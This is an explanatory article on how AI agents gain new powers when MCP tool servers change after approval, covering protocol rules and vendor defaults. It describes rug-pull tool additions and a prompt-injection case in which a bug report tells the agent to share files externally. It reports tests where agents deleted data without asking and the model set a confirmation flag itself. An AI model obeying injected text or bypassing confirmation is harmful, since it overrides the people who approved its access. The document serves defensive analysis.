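# How AI agents gain new permissions when their tool servers change after deployment

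## What is a tool server, and how can it give an agent new powers after deployment?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions as well as writing text. The model itself only produces text, so it acts through tools, which are software functions that each do one kind of thing, such as searching a database or sending a message. A tool server is a program that offers a set of these tools to an agent. It may run on the user's computer or on an outside company's machines, and whoever maintains it can change it long after the agent is deployed. The agent may then be able to do things that nobody considered when they approved the server.

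The common standard for connecting agents to tool servers is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for the separate connectors that developers had been building for every data source. By May 2026, the US National Security Agency's security guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* described it as the de facto standard, used in fields including finance, law and software development.

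### From connection to tool call

Suppose a software company keeps its bugs and planned features in an online project tracker, and the tracker's vendor runs a tool server for it. One team wants its agent to answer questions about the state of the work. The server offers three read-only tools: `list_projects`, `search_issues` and `read_issue`. An administrator looks at them, finds nothing worrying and approves the server by name. A team member then signs in so that the server can act through that person's tracker account.

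Inside the AI application, a component called the client handles all traffic with the server. Each server gets its own client, according to the architecture overview from the Model Context Protocol project, which maintains the standard. For example, the code editor Visual Studio Code creates one client for the error-monitoring service Sentry and another for a server that reads local files.

The client first requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns a definition for each tool, containing a name, a description for the model to read, and an input schema, which specifies in machine-readable form the arguments the tool accepts and their allowed values. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), gives the example of a `get_weather` tool whose schema requires one argument, a location given as text. The client passes the definitions to the model along with the conversation.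 When someone on the team asks what is delaying the release, the model writes a call to `search_issues` with suitable search terms. The client sends the call, the server runs the search in the tracker, and the client adds the result to the conversation.

Nobody has to program the agent to use a particular tool. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, points out that the model decides whether and when to use a tool based on free text supplied by the server. Adding a definition to the tool list is therefore enough to give the agent a new action.

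A tool call carries the tool's name and its arguments, but no reference to the list in which the client found the tool. A personal blog post, tianpan.co's *The MCP Tool List Grew Mid-Session and Your Agent Called a Tool*, examines this gap at length. The protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 also removed the opening handshake and the session, so each request is now independent of the others (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The server therefore can't tell from a call whether anyone on the client's side ever looked at the tool. If the tool exists and the account has the right permissions, the server runs it.

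### Local and remote servers

A local server is a package of code that the AI application starts on the user's own machine. A remote server runs on someone else's machines, and the client reaches it over the internet. According to an Anthropic help page, MCP servers once ran only on machines like the user's laptop, but developers can now host them remotely for anyone to connect to.

An agent's powers depend on who can change the server and when. A local server stays the same until the machine fetches another copy of the code, and in principle the user controls when that happens. The operator of a remote server can replace it at any time, for every customer at once. The project tracker in the example is remote, so when its vendor installs new code, nothing changes on the team's own computers, and inspecting them would not reveal the update.

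### The grant and the offer

A post on tianpan.co distinguishes between a grant, which is what the administrator agreed the agent may do, and an inventory, which is what the server currently offers. The two look identical on the day of approval, but the post argues that a tool added to the inventory later is not part of the grant.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) formally defines a grant as a record attached to a single tool. The record holds the server's identity, the tool's name, a cryptographic fingerprint of the input schema at approval, the arguments known so far and the role of each, and a policy on which values the agent may use. A client can use this record to check whether the current tool is still the one that someone approved. The team in the example has only the server's name on record.

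The administrator here looked at three read-only tools and judged those. Deletion never came up, and it's hard to see how anyone could have weighed it. Silent expansion is growth in what an agent can do, after approval, that no person was asked about, so the term covers this case. Some administrators may well intend to accept whatever a server later offers, much as people who use an online word processor accept its updates, but the term applies even when approval is that broad.

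Six weeks after the approval, the vendor adds two tools. `delete_issue` removes an entry from the tracker, and `share_file` sends an attached file to any email address, including addresses outside the company. Both are reasonable features that many customers may have asked for.

Both can also work immediately, because the server acts through the team member's account. The tools were read-only, but the account could always delete issues and share files through the tracker's website. This mismatch occurs in practice. The NSA guide describes a GitHub tool server to which users grant blanket access, so its tools may read and write across both public and private code repositories.

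In week one, a request to tidy up the duplicate issues would have produced a list of duplicates. Now it can lead the agent to delete them, and "Get the client the latest design" can lead it to share a file outside the company. Whether a person gets a chance to stop this depends on the AI application. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) reports a small test with a dummy server that offered a `delete_note` tool. Under default approval settings, the researchers asked several products to delete a note titled "old draft". The coding agent Opencode and four toolkits for building agents deleted it without asking. Two other coding agents, Codex CLI and Crush, showed an approval dialog before any call reached the server. In another version of the test, the server deleted the note only if the call included a confirmation flag, and in Opencode and the toolkits the model filled in the flag itself. The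 delete tool was on the list from the start in these tests, so they show how products treat such a tool once it is there, as it is for the team after week six.

The client received the new tool list, possibly after the server sent a message that the list had changed. The architecture overview describes an application that refreshes its tools immediately on such a message and makes them available to the model, even in the middle of a conversation, so the model has the two definitions as well. The vendor may have mentioned the tools in its release notes. But none of these steps requires the administrator's approval. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026), a study of what users see when they approve a server, notes that the protocol has no mechanism to force a new approval when a definition changes. The NSA warns that users often remain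 unaware of changes to a server they already trust.

The team might still find out from its records, if it has the right ones. The approval record won't help, because the server's name is the same. The MCP registry, the official public list of servers and their published versions, won't help either. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 72,606 version records in the registry in August 2026 and found no tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. The tracker's own activity history would show a deletion, but probably under the name of the team member who signed in, as if that person had done it by hand.

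If the client keeps a dated copy of every tool list it receives, comparing the first day's copy with the one from week six shows both new tools before the agent has used either. A log of tool calls shows a tool only after the agent has used it, and according to the NSA, many implementations log little or nothing. The agency recommends logging every call with its exact arguments and the identities involved. The post on tianpan.co suggests also logging the time of the tool list that first included the tool, so that an investigator can tell whether the client ever received it.

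### Other routes to new powers

A new tool is the easiest kind of growth to spot because it adds a name to the list. An existing tool can also grow through a widening, in which it starts accepting arguments or values that it used to refuse. Ameur and colleagues found a real case in Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted only a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also accepted `shell`, which sets the program that interprets the command. A rule about which commands are safe may not hold if it was written for one interpreter and the agent can choose another.

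Developers would ordinarily regard such an update as harmless because every call that worked before still works. If *S* is the set of calls the old schema accepts and *S′* is the set the new one accepts, the update is backward compatible when *S* ⊆ *S′*. This condition places no limit on the new calls, so a backward-compatible update can still give a tool much more power. How much power it adds depends largely on which argument is new. Ameur and colleagues separate arguments that decide what a tool acts on, where data goes or how an action runs from those that only filter or page through results. A new argument that limits the number of results from the tracker's `search_issues` would add little power. But with a new argument for a web address to which the server delivers the results, a tool that the administrator approved as read-only could send company data anywhere.

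In a hidden behaviour change, a tool does something different while its definition stays the same. For example, `read_issue` might begin to return private comments or notify everyone who follows the issue. Saved tool lists from before and after the change would be identical. *ProbeID* (2026) reports the results of test calls sent to 59 tools on real servers and repeated a day later. Four tools had changed by more than their normal variation. The researchers had to reinstall four of the servers between the two rounds, and three further tools behaved differently afterwards, even though the researchers used the recorded version numbers. One possible cause is that a package's version number does not necessarily fix the versions of the other packages it loads. These results show that a tool's behaviour can change even when its definition or version number does not, but a change in output does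 not necessarily mean that the tool has gained any power.

A new package version can bring any of these kinds of change. If the team had chosen a local server for its tracker, the setup instructions might well have included a line beginning `npx -y`, followed by the package's name. Chi explains in *npx MCP server install is not installation*, a post on a software vendor's blog, that this line names no version, so the machine fetches the latest one from npm, a public store of JavaScript packages, when the client starts. Restarting the application could therefore add `delete_issue`, and the restart would look like any other.

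A remote server's registry entry can keep its name but change its address to a different host. A client that looks up the entry again then reaches different machines, perhaps under different control. Kraishan compared the versions of 8,900 servers that had published more than one and found that 370, about 4 percent, had moved to another host. Neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a company changing its hosting provider from a stranger taking over the name.

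In the last route, someone broadens the permissions of the credential a tool works through, such as the team member's sign-in. The server itself doesn't need to change. If the company makes the team member a tracker administrator, `search_issues` may start to return confidential projects. New tools may appear too, since Model Context Protocol allows a server to list only the tools that the caller's permissions cover. *MCP02:2025*, from the software-security organisation OWASP, uses the term scope creep for narrow permissions that people expand over time, for convenience or by accident. An illustrative scenario in Microsoft's *MCP02* begins with a code-quality server that has read-only access to a company's repositories. Six months later, a developer grants it write access for a feature that updates documentation. The company eventually drops the feature, but the write access stays, and nobody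 reconsiders what else the agent could do with it.

### Ordinary vendors and hostile ones

Most of these changes are ordinary feature work. Kraishan thinks the 370 moved addresses are mostly routine migrations, though the study did not contact the hosts to check. In *Four MCP packages, four ways the supply chain shifted in two weeks*, Onyekwere uses a monitor of nearly a thousand npm packages to show changes that users would never see at installation, and states that the packages named are not malicious. No one has measured the intent behind changes across all servers, so "most" rests on the judgement of people who watch these changes closely. That judgement seems safe, because adding features is a normal part of a vendor's business.

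A hostile vendor would use the same routes. It could offer three harmless tools, wait for approval and then add `share_file`, which security researchers call a rug pull. To the client, this update looks the same as an honest vendor's. Ameur and colleagues therefore put careless and malicious servers in one threat model and ask only whether the agent's authority has grown.

Harm can also occur without a hostile vendor. Project trackers often contain text from outsiders, such as bug reports from customers. Someone could include an instruction in a bug report to send the attached files to an outside address, and the agent might follow it when it reads the report. This attack is known as prompt injection. In week one, the tracker's server had no tool that the agent could have used to carry out the instruction, but after week six it has `share_file`.

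## What does the protocol require when a server's tools change?

MCP has rules for how a client learns that a server's tools have changed, but none requires anyone to approve the change. In the tracker example, the vendor can add `delete_issue` and `share_file`, and the client can pass both to the model, without either breaking a rule.

The specification uses capitalized words to show how binding each rule is. MUST is an absolute requirement, SHOULD is a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason, and MAY is an option.

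### The three messages

A client asks for a server's tools with a `tools/list` request. Part of the tracker's reply might look like this:

```json
{
  "tools": [{
    "name": "search_issues",
    "description": "Find issues that match a query",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {"query": {"type": "string"}},
      "required": ["query"]
    }
  }],
  "ttlMs": 300000
}
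```

Under the current Model Context Protocol specification, a server MUST return the tools currently available to the caller. This set MAY change over time. It MUST NOT differ between connections, but it MAY depend on the caller's sign-in. An administrator who reviews the tools through one account may therefore see a different list from the one a team member's agent receives.

When the model picks a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request:

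```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_issues",
    "arguments": {"query": "blocking the release"}
  }
}
```

The server MUST validate the arguments of each tool call and apply its access controls. It returns an "Unknown tool" error if the requested tool doesn't exist. The server checks calls against the current version of the tool, so a call that uses an argument added last night passes.

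The third message is the notification that the list has changed:

```json
{"method": "notifications/tools/list_changed"}
```

The server's notification does not describe the change, so the client has to send `tools/list` again, which returns the whole new list. To find out whether the vendor added a tool, reworded a description or widened an argument, the client must compare that list with an older copy, which the specification does not require it to keep.

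### Duties of servers and clients

These are the main duties that bear on a change of tools:

| Step | Server | Client |
|---|---|---|
| Listing tools | MUST return the currently available tools; SHOULD keep their order stable | SHOULD show the user which tools the model can use |
| Calling a tool | MUST validate arguments and apply access controls | SHOULD show the arguments, ask before sensitive operations and log the call |
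| Changing the list | SHOULD notify subscribed clients, if it has declared that it sends such notifications | SHOULD fetch the list again once its copy is out of date |

The protocol does not require re-approval when a server's tools change. The specification's page on tools requires a client to reject a tool in only one case. On a remote connection, the client MUST leave out any tool whose definition contains invalid settings for HTTP headers (the labels attached to a web request). The page has no such rule for a tool that nobody has reviewed.

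The closest thing to an approval rule applies to individual calls. A key principle in the November 2025 revision is that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool" (Model Context Protocol, 2025), where a host is the AI application. The July 2026 page on tools has a weaker rule, that there SHOULD always be a person who can deny a call. An application that follows either rule would at least show a prompt before the agent deletes its first issue. But the user would be judging one deletion, perhaps without knowing that the tool is new, and the administrator who approved the server might never hear of it.

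### A server's own labels

A tool definition can also include labels, which the specification calls annotations. A server can set `readOnlyHint` to indicate that a tool changes nothing, `destructiveHint` to indicate that its changes may destroy something, and `openWorldHint` to indicate that it deals with outside parties. According to a Model Context Protocol blog post (2026), a tool without labels is treated as the risky case on all three: able to make changes, possibly destructive, and able to deal with outside parties.

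Clients MUST treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. According to the blog post, this is because a server can claim that a tool is read-only "and delete your files anyway". When the labels were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it can't trust. The maintainers compromised by making every label a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

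That decision depends on which servers the client trusts, and according to the same post, most clients treat installation as the sign of trust. A client that trusts the tracker's server may skip the confirmation prompt for any tool labelled read-only, including one added six weeks later. Skipping the prompt can be unsafe even when the label is accurate. If `search_issues` gains an argument that sends its results to a web address, it still changes nothing in the tracker, so an honest vendor might well keep the read-only label.

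### The revision of 28 July 2026

The July revision removed the handshake in which a client and a server agreed on a protocol version and exchanged their capabilities. According to Model Context Protocol's release announcement, each request now carries this information, so any copy of a server can answer it, which makes large services easier to run.

The revision also requires clients to opt in to change notifications, which servers could previously send unsolicited. A client now has to open a stream with a `subscriptions/listen` request and set `toolsListChanged` to true. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the server MUST acknowledge the request before sending any notification on the stream, and it MUST NOT send notification types the client did not request. If a client never subscribes, the server is not allowed to notify it of new tools, even dangerous ones.

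Subscribed clients can miss a change too. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the server in the project's Python toolkit sends each notification only once, so a client whose stream drops has to subscribe and fetch the list again. The TypeScript toolkit does not reopen a dropped stream by itself, according to Model Context Protocol's *Subscribe to changes*. It has an option that fetches the new list after every notification and passes it to a function the developer has written. That function would be a natural place to compare the new tools with the approved ones, but the one in the documentation's example prints the number of tools instead.

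### A fresh list is not an approved list

Since July, every tool list must also include `ttlMs`, the number of milliseconds the list stays fresh. The Model Context Protocol proposal behind this field aimed to let clients store lists and rely less on notifications. The client SHOULD treat a list as fresh for `ttlMs` milliseconds after it arrives. Once the list is stale, the client SHOULD fetch it again the next time it needs it.

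Model Context Protocol's *Caching* gives an example in which a stored tool list expires after 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. The client fetches the list and stores it. Two minutes later, it needs the list again and uses the stored copy. Five minutes after the first fetch, the copy has expired, so the client fetches a new one. The tools then change before the second copy expires, and the server notifies the client, which immediately discards its copy and fetches the list a third time.

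Suppose the tracker's list works this way, the client has not subscribed to notifications, and the vendor adds the two new tools at 10:03.

| Time | Event | Is the client's list fresh? | Has someone approved every tool on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The client fetches the three original tools | Yes | Yes |
| 10:03 | The vendor adds `delete_issue` and `share_file` | Yes | Yes |
| 10:05 | Five minutes have passed | No | Yes |
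| 10:06 | The client needs the list and fetches it again | Yes | No |

At 10:05 the client's list is stale, but all the tools on it have been approved. A minute later the client has a fresh list, which includes two new tools that nobody has looked at. With a subscription, it would have had them at about 10:03. Freshness measures only how recently the client asked for the list. The server chooses `ttlMs` and MAY change its tools before that time runs out.

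A long freshness time can delay new tools only briefly. The Python toolkit stores lists by default but treats any freshness time above 24 hours as 24 hours, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*. Servers built with that toolkit send a freshness time of zero unless the developer chooses another value, so their lists are stale as soon as they arrive.

### Clients that ignored the notification

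Several clients ignored `list_changed` notifications for long periods. The developer Seuros found this with a server that offers a single setup tool at first and adds others once a project has a configuration file. The coding agent Claude Code ignored the notification, and the new tools appeared only after a manual reconnection. Seuros' *tools/listChanged Is a Bug, Not a Feature* notes that the specification had included the notification since November 2024. In a February 2026 update, Seuros reported that Claude Code version 2.1.0 had fixed the fault and that the coding agents Crush and Opencode also handled the notification. Seuros had submitted a fix for OpenAI's Codex, but OpenAI closed it because the company accepts code only by invitation.

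A thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, describes a test of Cursor's command-line agent. The server started with one tool, `trigger_refresh`. When the agent called it, the server added a second tool, `hello_world`, and sent the notification, but the new tool stayed unavailable until the session restarted. The thread also reports the fault in Claude Code, which seems to conflict with Seuros' account unless the fix missed some cases or the report concerns an older version.

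One reply in the thread noted that the 2025 specification implied that clients should fetch the tool list again but did not require it. The July revision partly fills this gap, since a notification now makes the stored list stale and a client SHOULD replace a stale list. The revision also appears to rule out the test server's design, because a tool list MUST NOT change as a side effect of another request on the same connection.

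A client that ignores the notification only delays the new tools, because it takes the whole new list at the next restart, with no more review than before. If the vendor adds `delete_issue` on Tuesday afternoon, the agent may have it on Wednesday morning. Keeping the old list also doesn't protect against a hidden behaviour change, because the server runs its current code whichever definition the client holds. The developers who complained regard the delay as a defect, because their servers save room in the model's context window by holding tools back until the agent needs them.

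### What calls and registry entries leave out

A tool call doesn't identify which version of the tool's definition was approved, so the server cannot refuse the call or report a mismatch if the definition has since changed. The client gets an error only when the change breaks the old call, for example by removing the tool or adding a required argument. A change that only widens what the tool can do doesn't break the old call, so it produces no error.

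The July revision also put the tool's name into an HTTP header, so that a gateway between clients and servers can allow or block calls without reading their contents. This would help a company block `delete_issue` by name, but it would not help with a widened `search_issues`, because its name hasn't changed.

The MCP registry cannot show when a server's tools change, because its entries hold no tool definitions. The example entry in Model Context Protocol's *Versioning Published MCP Servers* lists an email server's name, title, description and version, and the npm package that contains its code. Nobody can alter an entry after publication, which is useful for a local server because the entry points to one version of a package. For a remote server, the entry may hold only a version and a web address. The tracker's vendor could add tools at that address every week without publishing a new entry.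 According to Model Context Protocol, the registry also does not check that the publisher controls the address.

The omission is deliberate, at least in Server Cards, a closely related format. These are experimental files in which servers describe themselves, and they share most of their structure with registry entries. Model Context Protocol's documentation states that Server Cards "intentionally omit" lists of tools. Other registries include tool lists. Google Cloud's *Manage MCP servers and tools* instructs customers to update its Agent Registry whenever a server adds a tool or changes a schema. A reviewer can compare such a record with the live server, provided that someone keeps it up to date.

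### Open proposals

Changes to MCP go through numbered documents called Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). SEP-1766 would require servers to publish a digest for every tool, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the data it is computed from changes. A client could store the digest at approval and check it later. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design record for a product that controls access to MCP servers, listed the proposal as open and unmerged on 1 May 2026. The product's developers decided to implement it anyway because business customers were already asking for such checks.

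Other proposals cover version numbers and user alerts. *MCP Server Versioning and Backwards Compatibility* (Vaughan, 2026) describes draft guidance that servers should keep tool names stable across minor versions and move to a new major version when a schema change breaks existing calls. MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026) proposes alerting users in the conversation. If a change breaks old calls, the model would stop and ask the user to reconnect. If the server has only added tools or arguments, the model would mention at a natural pause that new capabilities are available.

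Both schemes sort changes by backward compatibility, which is a poor guide to what needs approval. Renaming an argument of `search_issues` would count as a serious change, although it gives the agent no new power, and adding `delete_issue` would count as a minor one.

The maintainers have recognised the problem but not settled it. The June 2026 *Security Charter* of MCP's Security Interest Group lists the meaning of `list_changed` after approval as an open item, with nobody named to lead the work. It also leaves open how to identify a tool across servers and whether a server's declarations about its tools are hints or binding contracts. A later version of the charter still leaves open whether changes after approval are "versioning, re-approval, or security events". MCP's list of changes for the next revision has two entries so far: an updated reference to a sign-in standard and the return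 of a metadata field that was accidentally dropped from the July revision.

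## What do agent products do with new tools by default?

The protocol leaves approval to the client, so whether an agent can use `delete_issue` when it first appears depends on the product that runs the agent. Some products allow new tools from an approved server until someone turns them off (default-allow), while others block them until someone approves them (default-deny). OpenAI does both. It holds back new tools on servers that a business connects, but lets new tools in published plugins go live after automated checks.

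| Product | A new tool on an approved server | A changed tool | Date of documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | On by default; off if someone has switched off "Allow all" | Not documented | Undated |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, tool list packaged with the agent | Unavailable until the developer republishes the agent | Old definition stays until then | Undated |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, tool list fetched at run time | Available once it passes automated screening | New definition applies once it passes screening | Undated; rollout planned for June and July 2026 |
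| ChatGPT, custom servers | Off until an administrator refreshes the list and turns it on | Old definition stays until an administrator publishes the update | Late October 2026 |
| ChatGPT, published plugins | Available once it passes automated checks, subject to workspace settings | Old definition stays until the new one passes | Undated; workspace settings, early December 2026 |
| Claude API | On by default | New definition applies unless the developer has pinned the list | Undated; pinning since 22 September 2026 |
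| Claude apps, connectors from the directory | Arrives without a new review; its starting permission is not documented | Arrives without a new review | Undated |

### Tools that work on arrival

In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, an agent can use every tool on a newly added server because a setting called "Allow all" is on by default, according to Microsoft's *Add tools and resources from a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server*. Turning the setting off shows a separate switch for each tool, and any tool the server gains later starts switched off. If the team with the project tracker had turned off "Allow all" in week one and left its three read-only tools on, the agent could not have used `delete_issue` or `share_file`.

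Administrators can switch Copilot Studio to default-deny with one click, but few may think to do it. Microsoft presents the switches as a way to limit an agent to its most relevant features and mentions the effect on future tools only in a note. An administrator who is happy with all three tools has no obvious reason to change the setting.

Developers who build Claude into their own software through Anthropic's programming interface, the Claude API, also start with everything on. Each tool has an `enabled` setting, and Anthropic's *MCP connector* gives its default value as true. A developer can reverse this by turning everything off and then naming the tools to allow:

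```json
{
  "type": "mcp_toolset",
  "mcp_server_name": "tracker",
  "default_config": {"enabled": false},
  "configs": {
    "list_projects": {"enabled": true},
    "search_issues": {"enabled": true},
    "read_issue": {"enabled": true}
  }
}
```

With this configuration, `delete_issue` stays off when the vendor adds it. Anthropic also documents the opposite pattern, a denylist, in which every tool is on except the ones the developer names. It recommends denying write and destructive tools when building a read-only assistant, and its example blocks `delete_all_events` and `share_calendar_publicly` on a calendar server. This advice is risky for a server that keeps changing, because any write tool the vendor adds later is on until the developer denies it, and the assistant is no longer read-only.

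An allowlist avoids that problem, but it matches tools by name, so `search_issues` stays on the list after it gains a new argument. Anthropic acknowledges that a server "can change its tools at any time". On 22 September, it released an opt-in beta feature that lets developers pin a server's tool list (Anthropic, *Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). The API records the list that the server returns and reuses it for the rest of the conversation if the developer's software sends the record back with each request. A new conversation starts with a new list unless the developer copies the old definitions into the request.

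Anthropic also runs a public directory of connectors, its name for services that users can link to Claude. Developers can add or change tools on a listed server by deploying new code, and Anthropic does not ask for a new submission. An earlier version of Anthropic's guidance, *Manage your listing after publishing*, said more directly that there was "no scheduled re-review" and that Claude would pick up the new tools on the next connection.

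A reviewer does approve changes to the tool names shown on the directory page, but the tracker's vendor could give agents a working `delete_issue` before that approval. Anthropic treats plugins (packages of files such as instructions and commands) more strictly. The directory runs each new version through the same validation and security scan as the first submission and keeps serving the old version if the new one fails.

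In the Claude apps, the owner of a Team or Enterprise account can set a connector's tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", either one at a time or by category, such as read-only tools. Members can't override the choice. But Anthropic does not state which setting a tool receives if the connector adds it later. If a new tool takes its category's setting, an owner who has blocked all write tools is already protected from `delete_issue`. If each new tool starts at "Always allow", the owner has to notice `delete_issue` and block it.

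Members may still be able to stop an individual action. According to Anthropic's training material, a member confirms each write in Cowork, the company's agent for office work, unless the "Always allow" option for connector tools is on.

### Automated checks in place of a person

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, used to work from a fixed list of tools. An agent's developer copied the server's tool definitions into a package, which Microsoft validated before publishing. Any later change to a tool, even a reworded description, needed a new package. Microsoft puts the delay at days to weeks. Someone at the agent's developer had to decide to include a new tool, but the customer's administrator was not necessarily shown it.

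Dynamic tool discovery removes that decision. In each session, Copilot fetches the current definitions from the server and compares them with the last set it received. It then screens every new or changed tool with automated classifiers, one kind for Microsoft's rules on responsible AI and another for prompt injection. Copilot blocks the changes that fail and makes the others available.

Microsoft describes no check on whether a new tool goes beyond what the customer agreed to, so an ordinary, accurately described tool that does so would probably pass. For example, a classifier that looks for hidden instructions would find none in the description of `delete_issue` if it simply said that the tool deletes an issue. Microsoft writes that its checks together "guarantee" that the assurances customers relied on at publication continue to hold, but this is true of some assurances at most.

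The rollout began with Microsoft's own agents. A roadmap entry of 13 May, *Dynamic Tool Discovery for Declarative Agents and Federated Copilot Connectors* (2026), listed the feature as in development, with release planned for June. Microsoft then sent administrators notice MC1330889, which the IT company itelio republished as *Introducing dynamic tool discovery for MCP-based agents and connectors*. According to the notice, Microsoft planned to complete the change for agents by the end of June and extend it to a type of data connector in July.

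Microsoft's current documentation states only that support for dynamic discovery will come later for other publishers' agents and for agents that customers build themselves. In June 2026, Voitanos, a training company for Microsoft 365 developers, still taught developers to describe each tool by hand because Copilot did not support dynamic discovery for the agents they were building. If the tracker's vendor publishes its own agent for Copilot, that agent may therefore still have a fixed tool list.

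Administrators can't turn dynamic discovery off. They can still block an agent or restrict it to certain users and groups, and Microsoft presents having no new policy to learn as an advantage. But when a useful agent gains an unwelcome tool, administrators have to accept the tool or take the whole agent away from users.

The administrator also gets little help spotting such a tool. A banner on the agent's details page warns that its tools may change, but the main catalogue of agents shows no such warning. According to the notice that itelio republished, the details page shows a placeholder instead of a fixed list of tools. Microsoft's audit log records people's interactions with the agent, but Microsoft mentions no log entry for changes to the tools themselves, so the log may not show when `delete_issue` was added.

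OpenAI uses a similar system for the plugins in its public directory, which can combine a tool server with written instructions for the model. It reviews the first submission thoroughly. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the developer has to provide a test account, a video walkthrough, five test cases in which the plugin should act and three in which it should not. After publication, OpenAI scans the server every day, and "eligible" updates go live once they pass automated checks.

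OpenAI's instructions don list what makes an update eligible, but an update seems to qualify if the scan finds nothing wrong with it. The scan checks each tool separately, so one flagged change need not delay the others. A new tool stays unavailable until it is approved, which appears to mean until it passes the checks. If OpenAI holds back a change to an existing tool, the plugin keeps using the old definition. If the server removes a tool, the removal takes effect after the next scan. OpenAI's reviewers look at a held change only if the developer appeals.

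Some updates are not automatic. A developer has to upload a new package to change the plugin's description or written instructions, and has to contact OpenAI's support staff to move the server to another web address. The rule about moving servers avoids one of the gaps in the MCP registry, where a server can keep its name and point to a different host.

OpenAI's instructions include a sample submission for a plugin that searches and summarises notes. One of its negative test cases is the request "Delete all my notes", which the plugin should not carry out. Suppose the developer adds a `delete_notes` tool after publication. The tool would make the plugin fail that test, but it could still go live through the automatic route because the instructions do not provide for anyone to repeat the original tests.

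### A frozen list until an administrator acts

OpenAI is much stricter about custom servers, which a business connects to ChatGPT itself. Once an administrator approves one, ChatGPT uses a "frozen" snapshot of its tools and their inputs, according to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*. Later changes by the server's developer don't take effect until an administrator reviews and publishes them.

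On the Enterprise and Edu plans, the administrator presses Refresh to fetch the server's current list. New actions arrive deselected, and the screen shows the old and new versions of any action that changed. If the team in the tracker example used such a workspace, `delete_issue`, `share_file` and a new argument for `search_issues` would all wait on that screen. No other product in the table documents a step where the customer's own administrator sees both new and changed tools before the agent can use them.

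This protection creates maintenance work for businesses. If the vendor renames an argument, the server may reject calls based on the old snapshot, and the agent's searches fail until someone refreshes the list. ChatGPT does not notify administrators that an app needs review, and the error message does not prompt the user to tell them. An administrator may therefore first hear of the change from a colleague whose agent has stopped working, which makes a careful review of the vendor's two new tools less likely.

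A new optional argument may cause no such error. The snapshot still gives the team some protection, because the model works from the old schema, which lacks the new argument. But someone could describe the argument in a bug report that the agent reads, and OpenAI does not state whether ChatGPT would refuse a call that used it. The snapshot also can't prevent a hidden change in the tool's behaviour.

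The protection may be weaker on the Business plan. Administrators can refresh the list there too, but it is unclear whether they can accept part of an update and refuse the rest, because OpenAI describes the switches for individual actions under its Enterprise and Edu plans.

### Write access for apps already in use

In April 2026 OpenAI added new actions to four apps that people had already connected to ChatGPT, including write actions where the services supported them. The update covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts as well as Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces. OpenAI announced it the day after the rollout in a developer forum post, *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps*. Linear is a project tracker much like the one in the running example.

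OpenAI advised administrators to review each app's settings before members connected or reconnected it. Several of the new actions needed wider scopes, the permissions that a service such as Dropbox attaches to a sign-in. Linear's were "read" and "write", and Dropbox's included permission to write files and manage sharing. OpenAI warned that people might have to renew their existing connections to Box, Notion and Linear before they could use the new version.

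Users who had to renew their sign-in got a second chance to refuse. This check works only if the old sign-in didn't already cover the new actions, and the one in the tracker example did. For Notion, OpenAI's announcement listed no scopes, so a person renewing that connection may have seen nothing about write access.

By early December 2026, OpenAI had a setting for new tools. Its *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes a "New actions" control that can enable all new actions, enable only new read actions, or disable new actions. Cassidy, a smaller company that sells business agents, offers much the same choice.

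For a published plugin, OpenAI's daily scan determines whether a new tool is available to anyone. The "New actions" setting then controls whether the tool is on in a particular workspace, and a separate permission controls whether ChatGPT asks the user before each use. If a workspace has disabled new actions, a new `delete_issue` tool should therefore stay off there even if it passes the scan.

This setting has several gaps. Some apps do not offer it, and for those an administrator can only control who may use the app. Disabling new actions does not affect actions that are already on, so an administrator who chose that option after the April update would still have had to find and turn off the write actions the update had added. A new argument on an existing action presumably does not count as a "new action". If it doesn't, the automated scan would be the only check on a widened `search_issues`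 in a published plugin. OpenAI also does not state which of the three options is the default.

The defaults for whole apps depend on the customer's plan. New apps are generally off in Enterprise and Edu workspaces until an administrator enables them, and on in Business workspaces. When OpenAI moved its actions for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides into the Google Drive app, the actions were likewise off for Enterprise and Edu customers and on for Business customers. The Business plan is aimed at smaller organisations, which are probably less likely to have someone watching for such changes.

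### Approvals attached to a tool's name

Most of this documentation covers new tools, with less on existing tools that begin to accept more inputs. Ameur and colleagues examined that case in a survey of eight clients, developer toolkits and scanners, dated 30 September 2026. Their test server changed a tool called `read_file` in the middle of a session. The new version dropped a restriction that had confined the tool to a sandbox and accepted a new argument, `webhookUrl`, but its name and description stayed the same. The server then announced that its tool list had changed, and the software under test fetched the new list and called the tool with a value that the old schema would have rejected.

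| Software | How the researchers checked it | What happens when a tool widens |
|---|---|---|
| MCP toolkit for TypeScript | Ran it and read the code | Sends the widened call without comparing definitions |
| MCP toolkit for Python | Ran it and read the code | Sends the widened call |
| Vercel AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications | Ran it and read the code | Silent by default; an optional check reports that the tool changed |
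| mcp-scan, a security scanner | Ran it and read the code | No warning, because it compares only descriptions |
| Visual Studio Code | Read the code | The old approval still applies |
| Claude Code | Read the documentation | Refreshes the list; permission rules match tool names |
| Claude Desktop | Read the documentation | Could not be determined |
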